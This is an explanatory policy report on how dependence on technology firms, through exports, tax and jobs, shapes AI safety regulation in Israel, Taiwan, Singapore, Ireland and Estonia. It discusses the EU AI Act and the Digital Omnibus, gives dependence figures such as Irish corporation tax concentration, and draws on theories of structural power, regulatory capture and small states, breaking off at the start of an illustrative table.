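# How dependence on a national tech sector shapes small states' AI safety regulation

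## What are small tech-dependent states, and what AI rules are at issue?

Israel, Taiwan, Singapore, Ireland and Estonia are small economies that rely heavily on technology companies for exports, jobs and tax revenue. Israel and Taiwan also rely on them for some of their national security. Over the past few years, each of the five has had to decide how strictly to regulate artificial intelligence, which many of these companies build, sell or make hardware for. Because these governments depend on the industry they regulate, one might expect them to regulate it lightly.

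Political scientists describe two ways that dependence on a tech sector could weaken AI rules. Structural power is the influence firms have, even without lobbying, because governments fear losing their investment. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, through lobbying, shared staff or reliance on the industry's expertise. Dependence can also push a state toward stronger rules, since a country that sells technology abroad needs foreign buyers to trust it. Which effect is stronger may depend a good deal on the state and the kind of rule.

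### The five states

In this report, a small state is one with a small home market and little power to set world rules alone. The definition is relative and has no population cut-off. Scholars of international relations still dispute what makes a state a middle power or a small one, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They classify Israel, Singapore and Taiwan as "AI middle powers", meaning places that host no leading AI developer but have some influence over how companies deploy AI and how governments regulate it. A state can be both small and a middle power, because it can have influence in its region and still be too small a market to make an American developer change a model.

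Taiwan fits the group awkwardly. It has over 20 million people, against fewer than 1.5 million in Estonia, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It still meets the definition because its home market is small beside those of the United States, China or the EU. Schwab and colleagues include Taiwan because it is a legal order that enacts and enforces its own AI rules, which is all a comparison of regulation requires. Calling it a state here takes no position on sovereignty. They also note that its semiconductor industry has a larger market value than that of any other jurisdiction they mapped, so leaving Taiwan out would omit one of the clearest cases of dependence.

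Tech dependence means the share of a state's output, exports, tax revenue, jobs or security that depends on technology firms, and how few firms account for that share. The number of firms matters because firms can leave. If a government collects a fifth of its tax revenue from three technology firms, losing one would cause a budget crisis, whereas losing one of a thousand would have little effect.

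The five states depend on different things: chips in Taiwan, software and security start-ups in Israel, the European headquarters of American firms in Ireland, electronics and regional offices in Singapore, and a young software sector in Estonia. They also differ in ways that might explain their AI rules better than dependence does. For example, only Ireland and Estonia belong to the EU. Because all five are dependent, comparing them can show how different kinds and degrees of dependence are associated with different rules, but it can't show what a similar state without a tech sector would have done.

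### What a government can vary

AI safety regulation means rules that aim to prevent serious harm from AI, including testing, risk assessment, incident reporting and bans. It is narrower than AI policy, which also includes subsidies, computing infrastructure and training. It covers both severe risks from the most advanced models and ordinary harm from AI products, and a government can regulate the second strictly without addressing the first. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among the severe risks. Ordinary harm includes recruitment software that unfairly rejects an applicant.

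Governments can vary the content of their AI rules, how they enforce them, and what they agree to abroad. The distinction matters for Ireland and Estonia because EU law gives them the same AI rules. If dependence affects how they treat AI firms, the effect has to appear in enforcement or in what they argue for while the EU is writing its laws. Governments have considerable discretion over enforcement. The law firm Matheson's *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* explains that the EU's AI law has direct effect in Ireland, but Irish authorities still needed a national statute to give them powers to supervise and enforce it. Every member state had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries out of 27.

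Israel, Singapore and Taiwan can also set the content of their rules. All five can sign a declaration or join an international network of testing bodies without changing domestic law, so doing either is weak evidence of strict domestic rules.

Rules also differ in legal force. Binding law carries a penalty for those who break it, while soft law, which consists of guidance, codes and standards, does not. The EU uses both for the most capable AI models. Its AI law obliges their developers to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. The code has some legal weight because, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must take a developer's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. Outside the EU, codes more commonly have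 no statute behind them and so lack even this weight. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 percent of the provisions they found on general-purpose AI are in binding law.

The last distinction is between rules on models and rules on uses. The EU's rules on models cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the base for other products, such as chatbots. The EU presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), and extra duties then apply however the model is later used. The EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools is a rule on uses, so it applies whichever model the product contains.

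The layer a rule applies to matters because a model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the model's training data and safety tuning, but someone may generate it anywhere the model is available. A state that regulates only uses has to wait until someone misuses the model. Most states take this approach. Prohibitions in the sample target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

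### The EU AI Act in outline

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, is directly binding in Ireland and Estonia. It is also a reference point for the three states outside the EU because it created the legal category of "general-purpose AI".

The European Commission describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which are used where errors can seriously harm people, as in hiring, credit or medical devices. Their providers must assess risks, keep logs and documentation, and arrange for human oversight. The third level requires only disclosure. For example, chatbot providers must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. Most AI systems in use, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest level and face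 no new rules. General-purpose models fall outside these levels and are covered in a separate chapter.

| Part of the Act | Example | Applies from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring | February 2025; the newest ban from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | CV-sorting, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
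| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Lifts, toys | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Models behind chatbots | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through the EU AI Office. National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems. They can demand documents, evaluate a system already on sale and impose fines. A 2026 amendment moved some systems from their supervision to the EU AI Office, chiefly those that a developer builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms.

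EU data protection law divides the work differently. The regulator in the country where a firm has its main EU base, called the lead authority, handles cross-border cases against that firm, so a small host country can be responsible for regulating a very large company across the EU. Under the AI Act, the European Commission handles the severe risks from advanced models, while Ireland and Estonia mostly deal with ordinary harms from products.

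The highest fines apply to banned uses. A developer that fails to control the risks of a highly dangerous model faces a lower maximum fine of 3%, although the EU AI Office can also require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the office's preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue fails.

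### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk dates in the table come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU law that amended the Act. It moved the deadline for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first of the old deadlines.

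The Commission's November 2025 draft was more flexible. The duties would have started six months after technical standards were ready for the listed uses, and twelve months after for products, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The final text on EUR-Lex drops the link to standards and makes those deadlines the fixed start dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) records that CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology firms, had asked for this change. That doesn't prove its lobbying decided the matter, since fixed dates give everyone more certainty. Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay.

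The reasons in the law's preamble are that standards and guidance were late and that member states were late in setting up their authorities. The second reason is relevant to the study of small states because national governments' slow preparation for enforcement helped loosen the common rule without any government having to vote against it.

The delay also does more than postpone. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date escapes the duties unless its design later changes significantly, so every extra month adds to the stock of exempt products. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

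The Omnibus delayed rules on ordinary harms, such as those for hiring software and medical devices, but kept the rules on catastrophic risk. It is therefore about half right to say that the EU "delayed its AI safety rules" in 2026. The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, although ACT, a trade group for software companies, had asked for relief from them. It also kept the existing bans and added one on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

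### Governing models built elsewhere

None of the five states is home to a developer of the most capable models. Schwab and colleagues test this by checking whether, by 30 July 2026, any developer headquartered in a jurisdiction had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for "frontier" models in a Californian law. Israel, Singapore and Taiwan have no such developer. Neither do Ireland and Estonia, because the EU as a whole has none. Even France's Mistral falls below the threshold on estimated computing power.

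According to the study, each of these places must govern models from abroad, made "by companies it cannot license or tax". That description fits Ireland badly, because Google runs its European business from Dublin and pays tax there. That tax revenue is much of the reason for suspecting the Irish state of leniency. The description is more accurate for the other four.

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out, thinks states in that position can do very little about the models themselves and should concentrate on how companies deploy them. Even the EU's influence outside its borders is disputed. One side holds that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller paperwork for European customers, so strict EU rules don't change what is sold elsewhere. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that developers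 will sell the European version everywhere because customising a model for each market is expensive. The reply seems stronger for severe risks, where a fix may mean changing the model, and weaker for disclosure duties. The EU is a market of some 450 million people, so Singapore could not hope to have the same effect alone.

If a small state has no binding rules on advanced models, its government may be protecting an industry, or it may just think that such rules would achieve nothing. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the wider sample imposes a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated, not even much larger economies such as Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. The absence of such a duty in Israel, Singapore or Taiwan is therefore weak evidence about the effect of dependence. Their rules on how AI is used and their treatment of the firms located there are better evidence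 of that effect.

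## How much do the five economies depend on technology?

Technology accounts for more than half of exports in both Israel and Taiwan. Ireland's dependence is clearest in its tax revenue, more than a tenth of which probably comes from two American technology groups. Singapore's dependence is harder to measure because its official statistics track how digital the whole economy is, not how much of it relies on technology firms.

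Each government defines the tech sector differently, so the figures below are a poor basis for ranking the five economies. A blank cell means that the figure is missing, not that it is zero.

| State, and what the figures count | GDP | Exports | Jobs | Tax | Largest firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: high-tech manufacturing and services | 18.3% (2025) | 58% (2025) | 11.4% (2025) | About 25% (2023) | |
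| Taiwan: electronic components; information, communication and audio-visual goods | | 83%, of which integrated circuits 32% (October 2026) | | | TSMC: market value US$1.43 trillion (March 2026) |
| Singapore: digital economy; tech professionals | 19.3%; information and communications sector alone about 6% (2025) | | 5.4% (2025) | | |
| Ireland: corporation tax payers | | | | Information and communication sector: 21% of corporation tax (2025) | Top three groups: 46% of corporation tax (2024); top ten: 59% (2025) |
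| Estonia | | | | | |

### What the percentages count

Published estimates of high-tech's share of Israel's GDP range from 17 to 20 percent. The 18.3 percent in the table comes from *In 2025, High-Tech Output Grew in Real Terms By 8.2%*, published by the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that supports technology firms. An earlier report by the agency gave 17 percent, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli high-tech faces slowdown in jobs and startups; yet record exits surge*. *The Contribution of Israel's High-Tech Sector to Economic Resilience and Macroeconomic Performance*, a Reichman University paper, gives 20 percent for 2023.

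Data revisions probably explain part of the gap. Israel's statistics bureau can revise its estimates for up to four years, and the authority notes that recent shares are now slightly lower than the preliminary ones it published for 2023 and 2024. The 20 percent figure for 2023 may therefore be an early estimate. But revisions can't easily explain the whole gap, because a report by Sergei Sumkin, described in Ynetnews' *Israel's high-tech R&D jobs fall for first time, raising brain drain fears*, still puts the sector at a fifth of GDP in 2025. That figure could reflect rounding or a wider definition of high-tech. The disagreement matters little here, since estimates of the sector's share of exports all fall between 52 and 58 percent.

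The Israeli tax figure is less certain. The Reichman paper attributes a quarter of total tax revenue in 2023 to high-tech, whereas Ynetnews reports a quarter of direct tax revenue in 2025. Direct taxes, such as those on income and profits, are only part of what a government collects, so a quarter of them is much less money.

Singapore's 19.3 percent and Israel's 18.3 percent measure different things. Singapore's official "digital economy" covers the information and communications sector plus digitalisation in every other industry, such as a bank's online services (Young, *Singapore's digital economy employs 222,000 and accounts for 20% of GDP*, 2026). The sector itself contributed S$47.1 billion and digitalisation elsewhere S$97 billion, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026). On those numbers, even with telephone companies included, the sector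 alone produces a little over 6 percent of GDP, close to the 6 percent that GovInsider's *Non-technology sector accounts for more than two-thirds of digital growth* (2025) gave for 2024.

Singapore has 222,200 tech professionals, but 59 percent of them work outside the information and communications sector, in industries such as finance and manufacturing. The 91,300 who work in that sector are about 2 percent of the country's workers. This narrower count is a closer measure of tech dependence as defined earlier, though it probably understates it because it leaves out electronics factories.

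Taiwan's 83 percent is high partly because it comes from a record month for exports. EconoTimes' *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026) reports that exports in October 2026 were 58.9 percent above those of a year earlier, and that imports rose even faster, by 75.1 percent. Exports include the full price of a server that a Taiwanese factory assembles from foreign parts, but GDP includes only the value the factory adds. Technology's share of Taiwan's output is therefore likely to be well below its share of exports. *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026) reports integrated circuit exports of US$31.17 billion that month, about a third of the total.

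TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, had October sales of US$17.88 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. Reports 59.7% October Revenue Gain* (2026). That equals 18 percent of Taiwan's exports, but not all of those sales are exports from Taiwan, because TSMC also sells to customers there and makes some chips abroad. TSMC must also make up a very large share of Taiwan's stock market. Its market value doubled in a year to US$1.427 trillion, making it the ninth most valuable company in the world, according to Taipei Times' *TSMC doubles market cap, climbs to ninth in rankings* (2026).

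### Ireland's largest taxpayers

Ireland collected €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, almost a third of all its tax revenue, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026), a report by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. The figure excludes back tax that Apple paid after an EU court ruling. Foreign-owned multinationals paid 87 percent of the €32.9 billion. The ten largest corporate groups paid 59 percent, or €19.5 billion, and they tend to be the same groups each year. The ten that paid most in 2021 still paid nearly half of the total in 2025.

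The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026), the state's independent budget watchdog, estimates that the three largest payers' share of corporation tax rose from 32 percent in 2017 to 46 percent in 2024. Two of the three are technology groups and the other is a pharmaceutical group. In *More concentration, more risk*, an article for the council, Cronin (2026) estimates that the two technology groups paid almost €11 billion in 2024, or nearly 40 percent of corporation tax. Since corporation tax is about three-tenths of all tax, the two groups would account for roughly 12 percent of the state's tax revenue.

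Cronin does not name the firms, but the Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) does. Cronin describes the estimates as cruder than the council would like, because the groups' Irish subsidiaries do not publish enough information.

Revenue's breakdown by industry understates this dependence. It attributes €7 billion of the 2025 total to the information and communication sector and €2.6 billion to computer manufacturing. The changes Revenue reports imply that these two categories together paid about €10.5 billion in 2024, slightly less than Cronin's estimate for two technology groups alone. If that estimate is roughly right, technology groups must also pay a good deal of tax through subsidiaries that Revenue classifies under other industries, such as wholesale trade. The 21 percent in the table is therefore better read as a minimum.

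These groups matter far less as employers than as taxpayers. The ten largest taxpayers, including those outside technology, had about 43,000 jobs on their Irish payrolls in 2025. By comparison, Israeli high-tech employs about 400,000 people.

### What one departure would do to the Irish budget

Suppose one of the two technology groups left Ireland and took all its taxable profits with it. Cronin does not split the €11 billion between them, so take half, €5.5 billion, as the loss. RTÉ (2026), the Irish public broadcaster, reports that the state spent €109.4 billion in 2025 and ran a surplus of €3.8 billion, leaving aside €1.7 billion in payments from Apple. (That sum matches the court-ordered back tax, so Apple's ordinary tax is still in the surplus.) Without the €5.5 billion, the surplus would have been a deficit:

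€3.8 billion − €5.5 billion = −€1.7 billion

The lost tax equals 5 percent of total government spending. This may be an underestimate, because it compares 2024 tax with a 2025 budget. If the group's payments grew by 17 percent in 2025, as total corporation tax did, the loss would be €6.4 billion and the deficit €2.6 billion.

Lost income tax would add little to the shortfall. Employees of the ten largest-paying companies paid just over €1 billion in income tax, or about €100 million per company. Even if all of one company's staff lost their jobs and found no others, the lost income tax would be around a fiftieth of the lost corporation tax.

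The government would also notice a missed payment within months, because more than half of the year's corporation tax arrived in June and November. Its planned savings would not cover the loss for long. The Fiscal Council calculates that the state intends to save €1 in every €8 of corporation tax between 2026 and 2030. At 2025 receipts, that is about €4 billion a year, less than this one group pays.

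A multinational can move the ownership of its patents and software from Ireland to another country, and much of its taxable profit with them, without closing an office. This would be nearly as bad for the budget as a complete departure, but barely visible in Dublin. It is also easier to do, which makes it the greater risk for the Irish state.

In Israel, by contrast, the sale of a single company reduced the budget deficit. Ynetnews reports that Google's purchase of Wiz, a cybersecurity company, "contributed 0.5%" to the reduction. If that means 0.5 percent of GDP, which seems the most likely reading, the sale brought in almost NIS 10 billion in one-time tax revenue.

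### Different kinds of dependence

Ireland depends on profits that foreign companies choose to book there. The benefit to the state is large relative to the number of people involved, and it depends on decisions made at a few US headquarters.

Israel depends on its high-tech sector for exports and jobs. High-tech companies sell 79 percent of their output abroad, and many began in Israel. The sector also depends on foreign companies and investors. According to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Israeli High-Tech Annual Report Demonstrates Strength* (2026), 511 multinationals operate in the country, and 47 percent of funding for business research and development comes from abroad, compared with an average of 9 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Foreign investors also supplied 70 percent of venture capital in 2025.

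Israel's high-tech sector consists of many firms, so losing one would usually matter less than in Ireland. The authority is worried about a gradual shift of jobs abroad. Private Israeli technology companies had 69 percent of their employees in Israel in 2019 and 62 percent in March 2026. The number of research and development staff in the country fell by about 3,500 in 2025, the first drop in a decade. These changes have no obvious connection to AI rules. The authority points to the growing use of AI tools as one possible reason for the change in staffing, and the strong shekel may do more damage than any regulator could. The authority calculates that the shekel's rise between 2024 and 2025 reduced high-tech output by NIS 21 billion, or 1.1 percent of GDP, though this illustration ignores offsetting effects such as cheaper imports.

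Taiwan relies on one industry, chip manufacturing. A chip factory is expensive to build and slow to replace, so TSMC can't shift its production as easily as a software group can reassign its patents. Other countries need Taiwan's chips, which may give them a reason to help deter a Chinese attack. Taiwan also depends on American demand, since 34 percent of October's exports went to the United States.

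Singapore markets itself as a regional base for foreign companies. The digital economy statistics don't count these regional headquarters separately, and a headquarters may contribute as much through trade and the professional services it buys as through its own output. Singapore also has a large stake in using AI. According to Xinhua, the share of small and medium-sized firms that had adopted AI rose from 14.5 to 23.4 percent in a year, and the share among large local firms reached 70.4 percent.

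Estonia's start-ups have mostly made software, from the early versions of Skype to the ride-hailing app Bolt. The country stands out because its government relies on digital services. Estonians use a state-issued electronic identity to sign contracts, file taxes and vote. A serious failure in those systems would hurt the government directly, even if no company lost business. Estonia therefore depends partly on trust in technology, which GDP shares would not capture.

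### Which of these firms build AI?

Taiwan comes closest to depending heavily on technology while having few firms that AI rules would affect. AI is the main reason its exports are booming. Hsu (2026), in *AI drives exports to near record high*, reports that the finance ministry's head of statistics credits worldwide demand for AI infrastructure, high-performance computing and cloud services. But TSMC makes chips, so rules on AI models or their uses would apply to other companies.

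Chipmakers would lose sales if regulation led AI companies to train fewer models and order fewer chips, but only a very large market's rules could have that effect. Even an extremely strict Taiwanese law on model testing would directly cost the island's main export industry almost nothing. Export controls, which restrict who may buy advanced chips, are a much greater commercial concern for the industry.

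In Singapore, rules on how AI is used would mostly apply to companies that buy or adapt AI, many of which are not technology firms. The *Singapore Digital Economy Report 2025*, from IMDA, the government's media and digital agency, found that firms most often used AI in information technology, customer service, and finance and accounting. Those uses mainly risk ordinary harms, such as a chatbot misleading a customer. Rules on severe risks from advanced models would affect these firms only indirectly, through the foreign developers that supply them.

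Israel has more companies that build AI products. Those classed as "core AI" companies received 35 percent of all investment in Israeli high-tech in 2025. No Israeli developer has trained a frontier model, so domestic rules on the most advanced models would again affect few local firms. A strict rule on how AI is used could still raise costs for some start-ups, such as one selling recruitment software. But the sector exports most of what it makes, so many of these start-ups have to meet foreign rules whatever the Israeli government decides. Estonian start-ups are in a similar position, except that the EU AI Act already governs their home market.

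Of the five economies, Ireland has the most direct link between national income and the companies that AI rules regulate. Microsoft, one of its top three taxpayers, sells AI products across Europe, and Google, which has its European base in Dublin, develops some of the world's most capable models. Eli Lilly, another large taxpayer, makes medicines, so AI rules affect it mainly as a user of AI. The technology companies' Irish tax comes from profits on phones, software, cloud computing and advertising, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of it is due to AI.

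Cronin warns that the biggest technology firms are spending heavily on AI in the hope of large profits that may never come, which makes future Irish tax receipts very uncertain. Cronin says tighter regulation could sharply reduce those profits, as could products that sell badly or changes of leadership. Changes in American tax, trade and industrial policy could also, in Cronin's view, make "a big difference" to where the firms locate.

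## How could dependence change a government's choices?

An Irish finance minister who took that warning seriously might grow cautious about AI rules without hearing from any technology company. Two works from 1977 explain why: *Politics and Markets*, by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, and an essay by the sociologist Fred Block on why capitalist states tend to serve business even when business people don't run them. Both describe capitalist economies in general, so their arguments need some adapting to fit a small state and one industry.

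### Power without lobbying

Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* explains Lindblom's argument that the state in a market economy cannot order companies to invest, hire or stay. It can only give them reasons to, such as subsidies, tax breaks and good roads. Because high unemployment or a recession can bring a government down, officials who understand this give business a "privileged position" without having to be bribed or deceived. If a minister ignores its advice, a consumer group can complain, but a company can invest somewhere else. Companies do not always win, as The New York Review of Books noted in its 1978 review of Lindblom's book, but they have to be satisfied enough to keep the economy working.

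*The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, Block's essay reprinted in Jacobin with a 2020 epilogue, explains how companies can influence a government's choices without coordinating. The politicians and officials who run the state need tax revenue, loans and public support, which all depend on private investment. Each company judges whether the country is stable, whether taxes will rise and whether regulators will interfere. Block calls the sum of these judgements "business confidence". If it falls, investment falls, which threatens the government's revenue, loans and support even if no company meant to punish it.

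Block also thinks business confidence can fall in response to reforms that would help business in the long run. A testing law could therefore frighten investors while parliament debated it, even if it would eventually make the country's AI products easier to sell.

Block had in mind left-wing governments, such as Salvador Allende's in Chile, whose programmes alarmed investors across the economy, whereas AI rules alarm investors in one sector. Block's mechanism should be weak in a large and varied economy, where AI companies could cut their investment without much effect on the total. It should be stronger in Ireland, where two technology groups provide about 12 percent of tax revenue. But the crisis Block describes begins with speculators selling the national currency, and that step cannot happen in Ireland or Estonia because they use the euro.

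The constraint can also fail. During a major war, according to Block, the government controls capital movements, and military production keeps the economy busy. In a depression, investors have little investment left to withhold. Franklin Roosevelt could take the United States off the gold standard in 1933 partly because investors still had nowhere safer to put their money, an advantage a small state can seldom count on.

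### Rules that few people watch

Companies may also get their way because the public isn't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied company takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers' influence came more from their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them than from campaign donations. Culpepper concludes in the final chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that the more the public cares about an issue, the less power business has over it.

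AI regulation includes issues that few voters follow, such as technical standards for record-keeping or the budget of a market surveillance authority, and issues that many care about, such as sexual deepfakes. The Digital Omnibus on AI fits this pattern, since it delayed the duties on hiring software but added a ban on sexual deepfakes. One law is weak evidence, though, and legislators had a separate reason for the delay, because the technical standards were late.

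Bohle and Regan (2021), in *The Comparative Political Economy of Growth Models*, apply Culpepper's idea to Ireland and Hungary. Both countries built their economies on foreign investment and continued to rely on foreign companies through a severe financial crisis, angry elections and changes of government. Bohle and Regan attribute this continuity to informal deals between business and state elites, which voters seldom got to judge.

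The protection did not extend to every foreign company. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while it kept courting German carmakers. The companies with structural power were those central to the country's growth. If Ireland works the same way, its government is likely to be more careful about regulating Google than about regulating a start-up that sells CV-sorting software, and one lenient decision about a small AI company would be weak evidence that dependence affects regulation.

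Large companies can also disagree. When British banks realised after the financial crisis that structural reform was coming, each began to fight for its own terms. This gave the government a chance to play them off against each other. An AI developer and a bank that uses its models may likewise want different rules, because each would prefer the other to be legally responsible.

### Expertise, staff and small capitals

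Regulatory capture works through close contact between regulators and the companies they regulate. An AI regulator needs people who understand AI, and in a small country many of them will work for those companies. The state can use their knowledge by putting them on expert committees. Culpepper argues that such committees favour business, because companies appoint many of the experts and outsiders rarely challenge technical decisions.

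The effect of staff moves between companies and government is less clear. Block calls direct influence "the icing on the cake", because officials with no business background would defer to investors anyway. Business people who enter government may also start to think like officials. A former Google employee in a regulator's office is therefore weak evidence of capture. It would be stronger evidence if the regulator copied a company's wording into its guidance, or repeatedly dropped cases after private meetings.

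In a small country, regulators and company leaders can easily meet. Peter Katzenstein, a scholar of small European states, remarks that if you give a party in the capital, you can invite all the important political players. This closeness could help a company win over a regulator, but it could also help the regulator hear about a dangerous product early.

Structural power and capture need different remedies. Better pay for regulators and stricter rules on changing jobs might reduce capture, but they would do nothing about a finance minister's fear of losing tax revenue.

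### Competing for investment

The pressure should increase when several governments want the same company. Blokland describes how Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people, attracted a Tesla car factory that other German states also wanted. Politicians in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which lost, argued over who was to blame. Brandenburg's economy minister posted cheerful photographs of Elon Musk and the building site, and said in an interview that Musk had promised to respect German labour law. A commenter questioned why a promise to obey the law was necessary.

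German permitting was slower than the minister's enthusiasm would suggest. At the start of 2022, Tesla still had no final building permit because environmental checks and appeals were unfinished. The factory opened that March, about eight months after production was due to start. Brandenburg could offer Tesla help and attention, but national law set many of the rules the company had to follow.

A company also loses some bargaining power once it has built a factory. This applies to TSMC's chip plants, but much less to patents held in Ireland.

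### How dependence could strengthen rules

A state whose companies export technology has a commercial reason to regulate it well. A foreign hospital cannot easily check whether an Israeli diagnostic system works as promised. If Israeli law required independent tests and punished false claims, the hospital would have more reason to buy the system. A careful company can pay for its own tests, but it can't stop a careless competitor from damaging the reputation of Israeli products. The industry might therefore accept a rule that binds every company.

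This works only if buyers know about the rule and believe in it. A government may also benefit from rules that look stricter than they are, at least until something goes wrong. Trust can also be based on something other than safety. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, describes Singapore as a neutral host for both American and Chinese companies. A reputation for neutrality may attract investment without showing that anyone's products are safe.

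Access to a large, strictly regulated market is a more predictable motive. An Israeli start-up that already follows the EU AI Act to sell in Europe would face few extra costs if Israel copied the law, so it would have less reason to object. But it would also gain little unless European authorities agreed to accept Israeli tests. Market access therefore better explains why exporters might tolerate a strict law than why a government would pass one.

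Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) suggests another way dependence could make rules steadier. It compared seven small European states, including Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands, with five large industrial ones. The small states could not control world markets, so they opened their economies, compensated people who lost out, and adjusted policy through bargaining between government, employers and unions. *The corporatist model and its value* (2010) quotes the book's conclusion that "economic flexibility and political stability are mutually contingent". People accept change more readily if they trust the system to look after them.

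In *Small States and Small States Revisited*, Katzenstein (2003) stressed that perceived vulnerability mattered more than trade statistics. Business and labour cooperated because they believed their country was too exposed to risk open conflict. A government with this outlook might negotiate AI rules with industry, revise them often and seldom reverse them, though the rules would not necessarily be strict.

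The theory may not fit the five states here, none of which was among Katzenstein's cases. He limited the study to capitalist countries that had entered world markets by the early twentieth century, which excluded Ireland and the small states of East and Southeast Asia. He later accepted that adding countries such as Ireland or Finland would have strengthened part of the causal argument. In 2003 he saw something similar in the councils of government, employers and unions that formed in post-communist Europe, including Estonia's neighbour Latvia. The scholar David Ost dismissed these councils as almost entirely symbolic.

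Negotiated adjustment can look much like capture, because in both a regulator spends a lot of time with the companies it regulates. Negotiated adjustment is more likely if consumers, workers or independent researchers also take part, and if the companies sometimes accept duties they had opposed.

### Pressure from other governments

States, like companies, can exploit dependence. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman argued that a large state can steer trade toward smaller partners and then use their dependence to get political concessions (as summarised by Akimitsu, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The large state has leverage because an interruption in trade that barely affects its economy may be disastrous for the smaller one.

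Taiwan sends about a third of its exports to the United States, but the United States also depends on Taiwan. Akimitsu estimates that TSMC does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that current AI chips require. American developers could not quickly replace TSMC. But Taiwan could hardly threaten to stop supplying them without severely damaging its own exports.

Hirschman's theory predicts that a dependent state will move toward its larger partner's position, whether strict or lenient. Washington, for example, could use its leverage to ask for lighter rules on American AI companies, or for stricter controls on who may buy chips. *State Capacity and Strategic Feasibility under Algorithmic Geopolitics* (Ku, 2026) compares how Taiwan, Singapore and Estonia try to keep some freedom of action under such pressure. In Ku's account, Taiwan's role in production constrains it, Singapore compensates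 through governance, and Estonia relies on institutions.

Hirschman also helped to develop a standard index of concentration, which is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share. Its maximum is 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal participants. In Ireland, three groups paid an estimated 46 percent of corporation tax in 2024. Even if those three paid equal amounts and each other company's share were negligible, the index would be about 705. Irish corporation tax is thus at least as concentrated as if about 14 equal companies paid it all.

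Governments helped to create this dependence. Dan Breznitz's *Innovation and the State* (2007), which compares Israel, Taiwan and Ireland, opens by claiming that globalisation has given emerging economies more ways to develop, contrary to popular belief. Breznitz writes that Israel sought to maximise research and development, while Taiwan relied on public research institutions. Ireland aimed above all to create jobs, so its present reliance on corporation tax is partly a by-product of that policy. Mayneris (2008), in *État et innovation industrielle*, was convinced by the case against a single model of development but thought that Breznitz had left crucial questions about industrial policy unanswered.

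This history makes it harder to tell whether dependence on the technology sector leads a government to favour light AI rules. An agency that has spent decades promoting research may favour them out of habit, and might go on doing so even if the sector shrank.

### An illustrative model

A simple inequality puts the main pressures together. Suppose a state adopts a rule if

σH + G > pR

H is the harm the rule would prevent worldwide, and σ (sigma) is the share of that harm that would have fallen at home. G is what the state gains from being trusted. p is how much the rule raises the chance that firms leave, and R is the revenue the state would lose if they left. All amounts cover the same period.

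The following numbers are invented. Let H be €1,000 million, σ 1 percent, p 0.5 percent and R €5,000 million. The state avoids €10 million of harm at home and expects to lose €25 million in revenue:

10 + G > 25

The state adopts the rule only if the gain G exceeds €15 million. Otherwise, it rejects a rule that would prevent €1,000 million of harm, because €990 million of that harm would fall on other countries.

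Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters.

| Invented case | Harm avoided at home (€m) | Expected revenue loss (€m) | Gain from trust needed (€m) |
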